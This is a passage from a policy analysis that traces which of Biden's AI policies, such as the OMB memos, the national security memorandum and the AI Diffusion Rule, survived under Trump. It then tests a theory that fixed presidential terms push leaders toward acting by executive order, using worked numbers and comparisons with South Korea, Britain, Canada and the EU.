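A March 2024 memo from the White House budget office told agencies how they could use AI. It restricted systems it classed as "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting", terms that Trump's advisers disliked. Trump's Executive Order 14179 gave the budget director 60 days to revise the guidance. The replacement, memorandum M-25-21, came out on 3 April 2025, ten days late, and a companion memo replaced Biden's guidance on buying AI.

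The new memo emphasises rapid adoption more, but it is recognisably a revision of the old one. Agencies still have chief AI officers and must still test the most consequential systems before using them. These systems now fall into a single category, "high-impact AI". The budget office probably rewrote the guidance instead of withdrawing it because the government was going to use AI under either president and needed rules for doing so.

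When Trump revoked the order in January 2025, NIST had already published its profile on generative AI, a supplement to its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation expected finished documents like this to outlast the order unless the new administration had a specific objection. Even if NIST withdrew the profile, companies could keep using their copies. The administration objected mainly to some of the vocabulary. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked NIST to revise the underlying framework, which predated Biden's order, rather than withdraw it. The requested changes were to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity.

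### The national security memorandum

Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 was a separate presidential directive, so it also stayed in force when Trump revoked the order. It lasted more than 16 months into Trump's term, until he signed a new memorandum on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum, along with the guidance issued under it. Trump's stated reasons were that previous administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" and made the military dangerously dependent on single suppliers.

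NSPM-11 directs defence and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers. The agencies must make sure, through contract terms or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the military relies on, or materially change it without the government's approval. They must also test systems for security and reliability, and may not use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance. The Defense Department had 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. Other officials had the same time to write a policy for AI in national security systems. That policy was to match, as far as appropriate, the budget office's M-25-21, which began as a rewrite of Biden's guidance.

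Reactions to NSPM-11 varied widely. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, criticizes the memorandum for paying only "lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare, by contrast, sees a more cautious administration. They disagree largely because they compare the memorandum with different earlier policies. It is more permissive than Biden's memorandum, whose accompanying framework listed uses of AI that agencies had to avoid, but stricter than the administration's own 2025 statements, which were mostly about removing barriers.

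CAISI survived the change of president but lost part of its work to other agencies. Trump did not address NSPM-11 to the commerce secretary, and its public text does not mention the centre. He gave the job of writing standard test methods for national security AI to the defence secretary, acting through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before Biden left office, his administration announced a far more ambitious policy, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The interim final rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

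Earlier controls had restricted the sale of advanced chips to particular countries. The Diffusion Rule required a licence for exports to anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the destination. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
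| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 H100 chips or the equivalent per country from 2025 to 2027, with more for approved companies |
| 3 | Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia | Presumption that Commerce would refuse a licence |

The caps for the middle tier measured total computing power, so a country that bought newer chips would get fewer of them. CSIS estimated that 50,000 H100s had the same computing power as about 13,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. A buyer in this tier could also get about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. American cloud companies could get general permission to build data centres in these countries if they met security standards and kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

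The rule also put export controls on model weights for the first time. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order, but exempted weights published for anyone to download. A company would have needed a licence to send controlled weights abroad, unless the recipient was based in an allied country and stored them securely. The controls also applied to models trained abroad on American chips.

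According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the rule's designers wanted to keep the largest computing clusters in the United States and allied countries while letting most trade continue. They also wanted to use access to chips as leverage over countries that might otherwise turn to China.

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. The department argued in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Some analysts outside the administration shared the diplomatic concern.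 CSIS warned that middle-tier countries might build their own AI industries around open Chinese models. Carnegie's analysts agreed that Biden had left out too many friendly countries, but they wanted Trump to keep the tiers and fix them. They argued that if Commerce restricted only the current smuggling hotspots, smugglers would move elsewhere and the department would have to keep adding countries.

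### Eighteen months on the books

Commerce had not rescinded the Diffusion Rule. To do so, it had to publish another regulation, which took 18 months. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the rule was still legally in effect.

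GAO also found that Commerce's decision not to enforce the regulation was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Commerce had argued that it was only describing how it would use its discretion while it prepared a formal repeal. GAO replied that an instruction to ignore a regulation in every case was a final decision that affected companies. Commerce should therefore have submitted the decision to Congress.

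The finding did not change the department's behaviour, but the law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the unenforced rule. The government has five years to bring a case over an export violation, so a future administration could in theory pursue sales made in the meantime. Companies could reply that they had relied on the department's announcement.

Commerce also struggled to write a replacement. It sent a draft for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March without explanation. Freifeld (2026), writing for Reuters, reported that a former official thought the withdrawal reflected differing views within the administration. Commerce had just called Biden's framework "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", but people who had seen the new draft told Reuters that it also looked burdensome.

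The formal repeal came in the November 2026 rule on data centres. It removed the control on model weights and the worldwide licence requirement for chips, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. But it added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion to China. Carnegie's analysts had predicted something close to this, and Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) is named for the new rule's resemblance to Biden's.

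### The chip controls that remained

Trump kept the chip controls that Biden had introduced before the Diffusion Rule. The 2022 controls covered China and other countries under an arms embargo, and the 2023 controls added much of Central Asia and the Middle East. Together they required licences for chip exports to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country, wherever those companies operated.

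Even so, ignoring the Diffusion Rule caused confusion about the older controls, apparently because Biden's officials had replaced the earlier country lists with the worldwide requirement. On 31 May 2026 Commerce issued guidance confirming that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences. Trump officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap that let such companies buy advanced chips freely, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). The November rule removed the doubt by restoring the earlier requirements to the regulations, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

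The export controls survived, but Commerce relaxed how it applied them. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain advanced chips bound for China and began to consider applications case by case, according to BTW Media. Exporters still had to apply for a licence but were more likely to get one.

### Legal form and political use

| Policy | Form in January 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
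|---|---|---|
| Developers' reporting duty | Proposed rule | Left unfinished; voluntary reviews serve part of the purpose |
| Cloud customer identification | Proposed rule | Left unfinished; an export rule serves part of the purpose |
| AI Safety Institute | Office under existing Commerce authority | Renamed and kept, with a changed role |
| Budget office memos | Guidance to agencies | Rewritten |
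| NIST profile on generative AI | Published voluntary guidance | Kept; the White House asked for changes to the underlying framework |
| National Security Memorandum 25 | Presidential directive | Replaced |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Interim final rule | Never enforced; formally ended in November 2026 |
| Chip controls of 2022 and 2023 | Rules | Kept; looser for some chips, extended to more countries |

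Legal form explains how each policy ended and how much work that took, but not which policies survived in practice. Trump could stop the proposed rules with a freeze and replace the memorandum with his signature, while Commerce needed a new regulation to remove the Diffusion Rule. That rule had the strongest legal form of anything Biden's administration did on AI in its final year, yet it never constrained companies that relied on Commerce's statement that it would not enforce it. The AI Safety Institute had no statute of its own and is still testing models under another name.

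A better guide to which policies survived is whether the new administration had a use for them. It wanted to test models, govern its own use of AI and keep Chinese companies from getting advanced chips except on its terms, so it kept the tools to do so. It saw no use for compulsory reports from developers or a worldwide system of chip quotas. When worries about cyberattacks and smuggling grew in 2026, it returned to some of the same problems with its own measures.

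This explanation can be circular if the only evidence that an administration wanted a policy is that it kept it. Several of these policies have earlier evidence. Republicans had attacked the reporting duty before the election, and Trump had restricted technology exports to China in his first term. Still, the evidence covers only eight policies and one change of president, and several of the policies overlap.

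The Commerce Department took more than ten months to propose the reporting rule after Biden ordered the reports, so it had about four months to consider comments and publish a final version before Biden's term ended. Even if it had finished in that time, Trump and the new Congress could have cancelled the rule under the Congressional Review Act. The department would have had to complete the rule by about the summer of 2024, less than a year after the order, to force opponents into a full repeal.

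## Why a fixed term favours fast action without Congress

Biden's officials ran out of time to finish their reporting rule. Every president works to a similar deadline, which may help explain why so much federal AI policy has come from the White House and so little from Congress. The argument runs as follows:

1. A president has a fixed number of years in which to get results.
2. Legislation is slow and may fail.
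3. An order takes effect at once, and leaves Congress, the courts and later presidents to react to it.
4. AI may change greatly within one term, so a policy that takes years to pass may come too late to matter.
5. A president who wants results on AI will therefore act early and alone.

The first three premises come from *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power* (1999), by the political scientists Moe and Howell, and *Power without Persuasion* (2003), by Howell. Both appeared about two decades before frontier models, so the fourth premise is an addition and the conclusion about AI extends their theory. The closest official statement to this argument is Trump's complaint about bureaucracy in his national security memorandum of June 2026. He was arguing for speed, but he did not base his argument on the length of his term.

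### The theory of unilateral action

For decades most scholars of the presidency followed Richard Neustadt, who argued in 1960 that presidents have little formal power and succeed mainly by persuading others. Moe and Howell thought this account missed presidents' ability to act without first persuading Congress to pass a law, as they had when they bought Louisiana, desegregated the army and interned Japanese Americans.

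They argue that most presidents want history to regard them as strong and effective leaders, and have "four years, perhaps eight" to build a record. The Constitution gives presidents room to do this because it is what economists call an incomplete contract. It specifies who makes decisions but not exactly how far their powers extend. The president runs the government from day to day, has more information than Congress, and can act where the limits are unclear before anyone else does.

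Congress is badly placed to respond. A bill has to get through committees and floor votes in both houses, and its opponents can stop it at any of these steps. A president who acts by order avoids this process, while anyone who wants Congress to undo the order has to go through it and then face a veto. Moe and Howell cite an override rate of about 7%. Members also tend to judge an order by what it does for their own districts, so some will defend an order they like even if it takes power from Congress.

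A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how much a president can gain by acting alone. Suppose that policies run from 0 to 10 and that current policy is at 1. The median member of Congress wants 4 and the president wants 9. The member whose vote decides whether Congress can override a veto wants 6. If only Congress can change policy, it passes a law at 4, and the president signs because 4 is better than 1. A president who can act alone moves policy to 6 instead. Most members would prefer 4, but they lack the two-thirds they need to override a veto. If the president went to 8, the member at 6 would join them and Congress could reverse the move. Moe and Howell think that models like this understate presidential power, because they assume Congress will respond whenever it has the votes.

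Howell attributes the advantage to the president's ability to move first and act alone. In several of his examples, the president acted after Congress had failed to pass a law. John F. Kennedy created the Peace Corps himself, using discretionary funds, after attempts to legislate for a volunteer programme abroad had faltered three years in a row. In the summer of 1998, days after the Senate abandoned a major tobacco bill, Bill Clinton limited smoking in buildings that the executive branch owned or leased. Clinton's order also shows that a president who acts alone may have to accept a much narrower policy than a law could have set.

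A president can sometimes get legislation by threatening to act without Congress. *Anticipating unilateralism* (2020) describes how Franklin Roosevelt warned in 1942 that he would control farm prices himself, although Congress had excluded them from his powers. Congress gave in and passed the legislation he wanted.

### A worked example

Hypothetical numbers can illustrate the choice between an order and a law. Suppose a policy produces one unit of benefit for each year it is in force, and the president has three years left.

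An order takes 0.25 years to prepare, so it is in force for 2.75 years of the term. It has a 0.3 probability of surviving the next four-year term, which adds 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 units, for a total of 3.95.

A law takes 1.5 years to pass, so it is in force for only 1.5 years of the current term. But it has a 0.9 probability of surviving the next term, which adds an expected 3.6 years. If the law is certain to pass, its expected time in force over the two terms is 5.1 years.

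A law that might fail is worth 5.1 multiplied by its chance of passing. The order is worth 3.95, so the law is worth more only if its chance of passing is above 3.95 ÷ 5.1, or about 77%. For a president who does not care what happens after leaving office, the order is worth 2.75 and a law that is certain to pass is worth only 1.5, so that president prefers the order.

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

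| Situation | Value of the order | Value of a law certain to pass | Chance of passage the law needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 3.95 | 5.1 | 77% |
| President ignores the next term | 2.75 | 1.5 | The order always wins |
| Next president is certain to revoke the order | 2.75 | 5.1 | 54% |
| Order depends on a new agency rule and takes 1.5 years | 2.7 | 5.1 | 53% |
| Seven years remain instead of three | 7.95 | 9.1 | 87% |
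| One year remains | 1.95 | 0, as there is no time to pass it | The order always wins |

With seven years in office, a president needs the law to have a better chance of passing to prefer it to an order. This may be surprising, because if short terms push presidents towards orders, more time should make them more willing to wait for Congress. But the extra years add the same amount to both options. Choosing the law still means 1.25 years of delay and a gain of 2.4 units after the term, and the risk that the bill will fail now applies to a larger total.

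A short term alone therefore does not make the order the better choice. The choice also depends on how long Congress takes and how much the president values the policy after leaving office. With these numbers, a president who is sure of passing a law should prefer it if they value a year of the policy after leaving office more than about 52% as much as a year of it while in office. The end of the term matters by itself only when too little time remains to pass a law.

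The fourth premise, about the pace of AI, has the same effect as indifference to the future. If an AI policy will be obsolete in three years whatever its legal form, its chance of surviving the next term is irrelevant, so even a president who cares a great deal about the future again compares 2.75 with 1.5.

### Doing both

A president can usually sign an order and also ask Congress for a law, though the example so far has allowed only one of the two. If the law passes, the order covers the 1.25 years while Congress is working, and the total rises to 6.35. If the law fails, the president still has the 3.95 from the order. On these numbers, doing both is always better than waiting for the law alone.

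Waiting can be better if the order would make the law less likely to pass. Members of Congress who already have the policy they wanted may lose interest in a bill, and opponents may become less willing to bargain. But the drop would have to be large. If a bill had a 90% chance of passing without the order, the president should hold off only if signing the order would cut that chance to less than about 27%.

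The premises give a president reason to act alone first, but no reason to avoid seeking legislation afterwards. *Swept Away* (Rudalevige, 2026) cites earlier research which found that directives complement new laws more than they replace them. Trump has also tried both routes on AI, signing several orders before the White House published its recommendations for federal legislation in March 2026.

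### How fast is an order?

The 0.25 years in the example is reasonable for an order that tells officials to use authority and staff they already have. Trump signed 26 orders on the first day of his second term. Other orders take longer, and the White House cancelled a planned AI signing in May 2026.

An executive order often needs further work after it is signed. The reporting duty in Biden's order, for example, depended on a new regulation. An order that needs a regulation can lose most of its speed advantage over a law, as the table shows. The finished rule would probably last longer than an order alone, which would make up for some of the delay.

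Officials can also slow a president down. Howell describes how Clinton, early in his first term, threatened to lift the ban on gay people serving in the military and met fierce opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third premise is therefore most accurate for revocations, instructions not to enforce a rule, and decisions on individual licences or contracts, and least accurate for policies that require an agency to build something new.

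### Do presidents act early?

If the deadline drives presidents to act early, they should issue more orders at the start of a term than later. The evidence that they do is weaker than the publicity around a new president's "first 100 days" might suggest.

*Trump has already issued more executive orders in his second term* (Hennen, 2025) lists the number of orders for each presidential term since 1937. The ten presidents from Dwight Eisenhower to Joe Biden who were elected to a first term and served all four years of it issued 2,114 orders in those terms. They issued 581 of these, about 27%, in the first calendar year, which is barely more than the quarter expected at a steady pace. Biden was the exception, with 77 of his 162 orders in 2021. George H. W. Bush issued only a fifth of his in his first year.

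Trump's second term appears to fit the theory much better. He issued 225 orders in 2025 and only 27 in 2026 up to 26 March, according to USAFacts' *How many executive orders has each president signed?* Executive orders are numbered consecutively, and the "Super Intelligence" order of September 2026 was the 288th of the term, so he had signed about 63 in the first nine months of 2026, well under half the 2025 pace.

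These counts need some care, because part of the 2025 surge in executive orders was a change of label. Rudalevige points out that after critics accused Barack Obama of overreach, he issued fewer executive orders and put similar policies into other documents. Trump did the opposite in 2025, issuing as executive orders what earlier presidents would have written as memoranda or even press releases, including one order about weak water pressure in showers. Hennen's figures show the same shift. Trump issued 245 memoranda and 220 executive orders in his first term, but 77 memoranda and 221 orders in his second by mid-December 2025.

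The timing of AI policy has also depended on events in AI. Biden signed his main order 33 months into his four-year term, and Trump's order of June 2026 was partly a response to Claude Mythos. The fourth premise can therefore work against the conclusion, because if the technology changes quickly, a president may not know in the first year which policies will be important.

### The last months

Presidents are also active at the end of their terms. The Los Angeles Times' *The plight of the lame duck* notes that an outgoing president usually passes no major laws but still controls the executive branch. In his final months, Clinton turned millions of acres in five western states into national monuments. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University counted the pages that agencies added to the *Federal Register* between 1946 and 2006 and found that regulatory activity also jumped between an election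 and the inauguration, especially when the presidency was about to change party. Page counts are a crude measure, since one long technical rule can add more pages than several important short ones.

The theory predicts part of this. When a year or less remains, there is no time to pass a law, so the president must act alone or not at all. But late action is hard to explain if presidents care only about their own time in office. An order issued a week before the president leaves achieves almost nothing in that week. Nearly all its value comes from the chance that it will survive, or from the effort the next president must make to remove it. Biden's administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule a week before he left office, so it must have placed some value on what happened afterwards.

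Such efforts often fail. When George W. Bush took office in January 2001, he immediately stopped the publication of new rules. He then imposed a 60-day delay on rules that had not yet taken effect, and undid several of Clinton's late environmental measures, including a tighter limit on arsenic in drinking water.

### Does the prospect of reversal hold presidents back?

Presidents know an opponent may revoke their orders, so they should value them less, but the effect in the worked example is limited. If the next president is certain to revoke the order, its value drops from 3.95 to 2.75. Congress would be no faster, and a law would still need a 54% chance of passing to be worth more than the order. Few bills on a disputed subject have odds that good.

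Moe and Howell's theory also has an internal tension. It assumes that presidents want a good reputation in history, which should make them care a great deal about whether their policies last. On the numbers above, such presidents should often prefer a law to acting without Congress, provided the law has a good chance of passing.

Presidents can get credit for an action before it has any effect, which may resolve the tension. On 20 January 2025 Trump signed a memorandum ordering agencies to deliver "emergency price relief" to American families. Two days later the White House praised him in a fact sheet for having delivered it. Rudalevige notes that prices had not fallen. A president who gets the credit on the day of signing loses little if the policy later fails or a successor revokes it. Rudalevige also reports that in the first half of 2025 almost a quarter of the text of the average order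 was introductory argument with no binding effect.

Acting alone also has a political drawback. Hennen reports a September 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 51% of Americans said that Trump was doing too much by executive order and 27% said he was doing about the right amount. But only 23% of Republicans and people who lean Republican thought he was doing too much. Those figures would do little to deter a president who worries mainly about his own party's voters.

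### When the other party controls Congress

The second premise implies that presidents will act alone more often when the other party controls Congress, because legislation is least likely to pass then. But for a long time, most studies found that presidents issued fewer executive orders under divided government.

Barber, Bolton and Thrower (2019), in *Legislative Constraints on Executive Unilateralism in Separation of Powers Systems*, tried to find out why. Congress is hard to study because there is only one and it changes slowly, so they studied the states instead. They collected nearly 25,000 orders that governors issued between 1993 and 2013, removed the ceremonial and routine ones, and compared each state with itself over time.

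On average, divided government made no clear difference to the number of orders. What mattered was whether the legislature could hit back:

- When the governor's opponents controlled at least one chamber but the legislature lacked a veto-proof majority, governors issued about 10% more orders than under unified government.
- When a hostile legislature did have the votes to override a veto, they issued about 51% fewer.
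- In highly polarised legislatures, where a majority has trouble winning votes from the other party, divided government went with about 21% more orders. In the least polarised ones it went with fewer.

The researchers also found that governors held back more when legislatures had other powers to use against them, such as suspending regulations. Whether legislatures can check executive power "depends on the legislature's capacity to retaliate," Thrower said in Vanderbilt University's *When legislatures can and can't check executive powers*. The study is observational, and governors do not command armies or control exports, but it explains the mechanism better than the federal studies do.

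A second explanation is that researchers were counting the wrong thing. *Divided Government Strategic Substitution and Presidential Unilateralism* shows that presidents who face a hostile Congress shift to less visible documents. The study covers almost 34,000 directives of many kinds and uses a statistical model of their wording to identify the significant ones, about 80 a year. When the other party controlled at least one chamber, presidents were 4 to 6 percentage points less likely to issue a significant directive as an executive order or proclamation. But the total number of significant directives was about 25% higher, after controlling for economic conditions, war and differences between presidents.

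Both studies suggest that Trump will keep making policy without Congress in the last two years of his term. From January 2027 he will face a hostile, highly polarised Congress that lacks the votes to override his veto. Governors issued more orders under similar conditions. Congress can still retaliate by holding hearings, blocking nominees in the Senate and refusing funds. If it does, Trump may well continue to make AI policy alone but do more of it in documents that few people read.

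### Midterm elections

Midterm elections shorten the time available for legislation. A president whose party controls Congress may lose that control after two years, as Trump did in November 2026. If a law takes 1.5 years to pass, the president has to start work on it within about six months of the inauguration to finish before the new Congress takes office.

This could be a reason to put legislation first, because orders, unlike laws, can wait until after the midterms. But in the first 100 days of his second term, Trump signed 143 executive orders and only five laws, a number of laws that Rudalevige calls a record low. Republicans controlled both houses, so hostility in Congress cannot explain that choice. He may have preferred orders because Congress is slow and because he wanted to be seen to act.

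An approaching election can also discourage unilateral action. Barber and colleagues found that governors issued about 11% fewer orders in years when the governorship was up for election, perhaps because voters would still remember an unpopular order.

### The two-term limit

The Twenty-second Amendment, in force since 1951, prevents anyone from being elected president more than twice. A second-term president cannot run again to finish the work and so, by the deadline argument, has more reason to act quickly.

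Until 2025, the record suggested that a final term slowed executive action. Eisenhower, Reagan, Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama all issued fewer executive orders in their second terms than in their first, and their combined total fell by about 20%, from 999 to 797. The drop was proportionally larger in the first year of the term, when haste should be greatest, from 292 orders to 183. In the same state data, governors in their final term also issued about 15% fewer orders than other governors, though the researchers included that measure only as a control.

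A likely reason is that a re-elected president has already issued many of the orders he wanted and has no opponent's orders to revoke. Trump is the only president since 1951 to return after a term out of office. His second term began with a change of party, so he had a predecessor's policies to cancel, as a new president does. That makes it weak evidence about the effect of the term limit.

### A constant cannot explain a change

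Presidential terms have lasted four years since 1789, but the number of executive orders issued per term has varied widely. Franklin Roosevelt issued 1,112 in his second term, while George W. Bush issued 118 in his second. Something other than the length of the term must explain the difference.

Growing polarisation is one possible explanation for the recent increase. Lowande and Milkis suggest in *We Can't Wait* that Obama's administrative methods may have marked the start of a period in which unilateral policymaking becomes a "habitual solution to partisan polarization". On this view, presidents act alone because Congress is deadlocked, and would do so even if their terms were longer. In the worked example, polarisation lowers the chance that a law will pass, which favours the order however much time remains.

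The effects of a fixed term and of deadlock in Congress are hard to separate using American evidence alone, because every president has had the same term length. Countries whose leaders have no fixed term allow a better comparison.

### When speed is a virtue

The case for fast executive action is older than the theory of unilateral action. Alexander Hamilton praised "energy in the Executive" in *The Federalist* No. 70, one of the essays he wrote to win support for the Constitution. *Reforming Presidentialism* (2023) contrasts this with George Mason of Virginia's fear that an elected president with popular support could become the most dangerous kind of monarch. More recently, the legal scholars Nzelibe and Stephenson (2010) argue that voters do better when a president can choose whether to ask Congress to authorise a policy.

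Moe and Howell write that legislators themselves may prefer to leave decisions to the president when a policy depends on the executive's expertise, when a subject changes too quickly for a detailed statute, or when a matter needs speed, flexibility or secrecy. Frontier AI meets all of these conditions. A developer may finish a model that can find serious software flaws months before anyone outside the company knows about it. Officials who want to test the model, warn the owners of vulnerable systems or ask for a delay may have only weeks. Some decisions are also irreversible, because once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, even if a law takes effect a year later.

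The ease of changing an order can also be useful. Biden let the Commerce Department replace the computing threshold in his order. If the threshold had been set by statute, correcting it would have taken another act of Congress. In the worked example, a low chance of survival only reduces an order's value, but some of that loss becomes a benefit when the first version of a policy is likely to be wrong.

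This is a strong case for letting the government act quickly on AI, but a weaker one for acting without Congress. The conditions Moe and Howell list are reasons for legislators to delegate power, and Congress could do that for AI before an emergency instead of leaving the president to look for authority during one. Speed also helps a president remove a safeguard as much as add one, as the revocation of Biden's order showed.

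Delegating the power in advance also has risks. Rudalevige notes that the main emergency statutes require only that the president declare an emergency, not that one exist, and that Trump used them in 2025 to justify tariffs by calling trade itself an "unusual and extraordinary threat". In a 1944 dissent, Justice Jackson compared a power of this kind to "a loaded weapon" that any later official with a plausible claim of urgent need could pick up. A standing power to act fast on AI would carry the same danger unless Congress defined the emergency narrowly and gave someone other than the president a say in whether it existed.

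## AI policy under other constitutions

If fixed terms explain why so much American AI policy comes from the White House, leaders in other countries whose terms have a firm end date, especially those who cannot run again, can also be expected to act early and without the legislature, while leaders without a firm end date can be expected to be more willing to wait for a law.

Two rival explanations predict different patterns. The first is that legislation depends on how many bodies can block it, so governments avoid it when opponents control a chamber or a veto, however long the leader serves. The second is that AI changes too fast for any legislature, in which case governments everywhere should prefer tools they can adopt and revise quickly.

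The United States fits all three, so its record is not enough to distinguish between them. South Korea, Britain, Canada, the European Union and China combine the same features in different ways.

### South Korea

South Korean presidents serve a single five-year term, so the deadline argument should apply to them at least as strongly as to a second-term American president. Yet the National Assembly passed a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, on 26 December 2024. The vote was 260 to 1 with 3 abstentions, according to Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*. President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law about three weeks earlier, and the Assembly had since impeached him.

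Work on the law began well before the crisis. Legislators tabled a first version in July 2020 (OECD, 2026), and the responsible committee unanimously approved a text combining 19 bills on 26 November 2024, a week before martial law, according to the law firm Yulchon. The opposition held a majority in the Assembly and could have stopped the bill. The acting president could have vetoed it, as IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out, but it became law in January 2025 and took effect a year later. Agreement was probably easier because the Act offers companies research support, data infrastructure and help for start-ups as well as imposing duties on safety and transparency.

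The South Korean case fits the fixed-term argument poorly but does not refute it, because the argument is about how presidents use their own powers, and Yoon had been suspended from his by the time of the final vote. His successors also sometimes acted before the statute provided for it. The Assembly amended the Act on 30 December 2025, largely to give a legal basis to steps the government had already announced, such as renaming the presidential committee on AI, according to MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025). The executive acted first and the legislature followed, as Moe and Howell describe, but South Korea's legislature responded within about a year, and both main parties agreed.

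### Britain

A British prime minister has no fixed term. An election must come at least every five years, but the governing party can change its leader at any time. Britain has had three prime ministers since the end of 2023, and the latest, Andy Burnham, took office in July 2026 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). This complicates the test, because a prime minister who could be gone within a year may feel more hurried than a president with a fixed four-year term.

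Britain is a cleaner test of the blocking explanation. A government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any bill it wants, because the House of Lords can delay most legislation but not stop it. Every government since 2023 has had such a majority, and none has introduced a bill on frontier models.

In November 2023 Michelle Donelan, then the UK science secretary, gave a reason for not legislating that closely matches the speed explanation. She told the Commons that a law would take about a year and the next models would arrive within six months, so "we don't have a year to wait". The Independent's *Government not rushing into new AI laws, says Science Secretary* reports that she preferred the agreement ministers had just reached with companies on testing models before release. The government had also founded an AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute,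 to do the testing. A month later, according to Computer Weekly's *No UK AI legislation until timing is right, says Donelan*, she added that ministers did not yet understand the technology well enough to legislate.

Speed explains that first choice better than it explains the lack of legislation in the three years since, because a bill takes only a year to pass. In January 2025 a new Labour government accepted that Britain needed AI legislation. It promised to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models and to give the institute a statutory basis, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). By December the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had all but confirmed there would be no bill, as Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025) reported.

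Unnamed Labour sources said ministers were holding the bill back to please the Trump administration, according to Fiona Jackson (2025), in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. This explanation has nothing to do with terms, blocking or speed. Britain could lose the institute's special access to American models. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, said this access was part of the reason for staying aligned with Washington, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

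Pressure for a law grew in autumn 2026. On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will get access to models before release, or that companies will act when its safety assessment differs from their own. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It also wants a separate regulator with power to pause risky training or prohibit a model's deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

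When senior MPs questioned him on 30 November, Burnham endorsed several of the committee's aims, including prompt reporting of incidents and independent checks on developers (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He did not adopt the committee's main proposal, an AI bill. He indicated that countries should agree on common principles first, and the government has set no timetable for its own law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes the G20 countries will sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, though he conceded that governments might need to start on safeguards sooner.

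Britain therefore has much the same voluntary testing as the United States. The main difference is the British institute's budget, which is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

### Canada

Canada's government tried to legislate on AI in June 2022, when it introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, which was mainly a reform of privacy law. Gowling WLG's *Federal privacy reform* describes how a committee was still going through the bill clause by clause two and a half years later. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, who was resigning, had Parliament prorogued, ending its session. Blakes' *Digital policy issues face uncertain future after prorogation of Parliament* explains that prorogation cancels every unfinished bill, and that a government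 must restart from the first reading to revive one.

The blocking explanation fits best here. Trudeau's party had no majority in the House of Commons, so other parties could hold up the bill. But the bill also had faults. The government had not significantly consulted industry or civil society groups beforehand, and its decision to attach AI rules to a privacy bill surprised many people, according to Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)*.

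Canada also shows that legislation can face a deadline even without a fixed term. Trudeau's departure ended the bill, much as unfinished American bills die when a two-year Congress ends. The federal government's administrative instruments on AI stayed in place, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What's Next After AIDA?*, so in this case executive policy outlasted the attempted statute.

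Canada's current government has proposed narrower laws. One would create a Digital Safety Commission that could issue binding orders and fines of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, according to BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*. On testing frontier models, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, has looked to other countries, as Burnham has. In September 2026 Solomon was discussing a "technology stability board" with other G7 countries, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

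### The European Union

Members of the European Parliament and the European Commission, the EU's executive, also serve fixed five-year terms. An AI law needs the agreement of more bodies in the EU than in most countries, because the Commission must propose it and both the Parliament and ministers from the member states must approve it. The EU still adopted its AI Act in 2024, three years after the Commission proposed it, although the fixed-term and blocking explanations would both predict little legislation.

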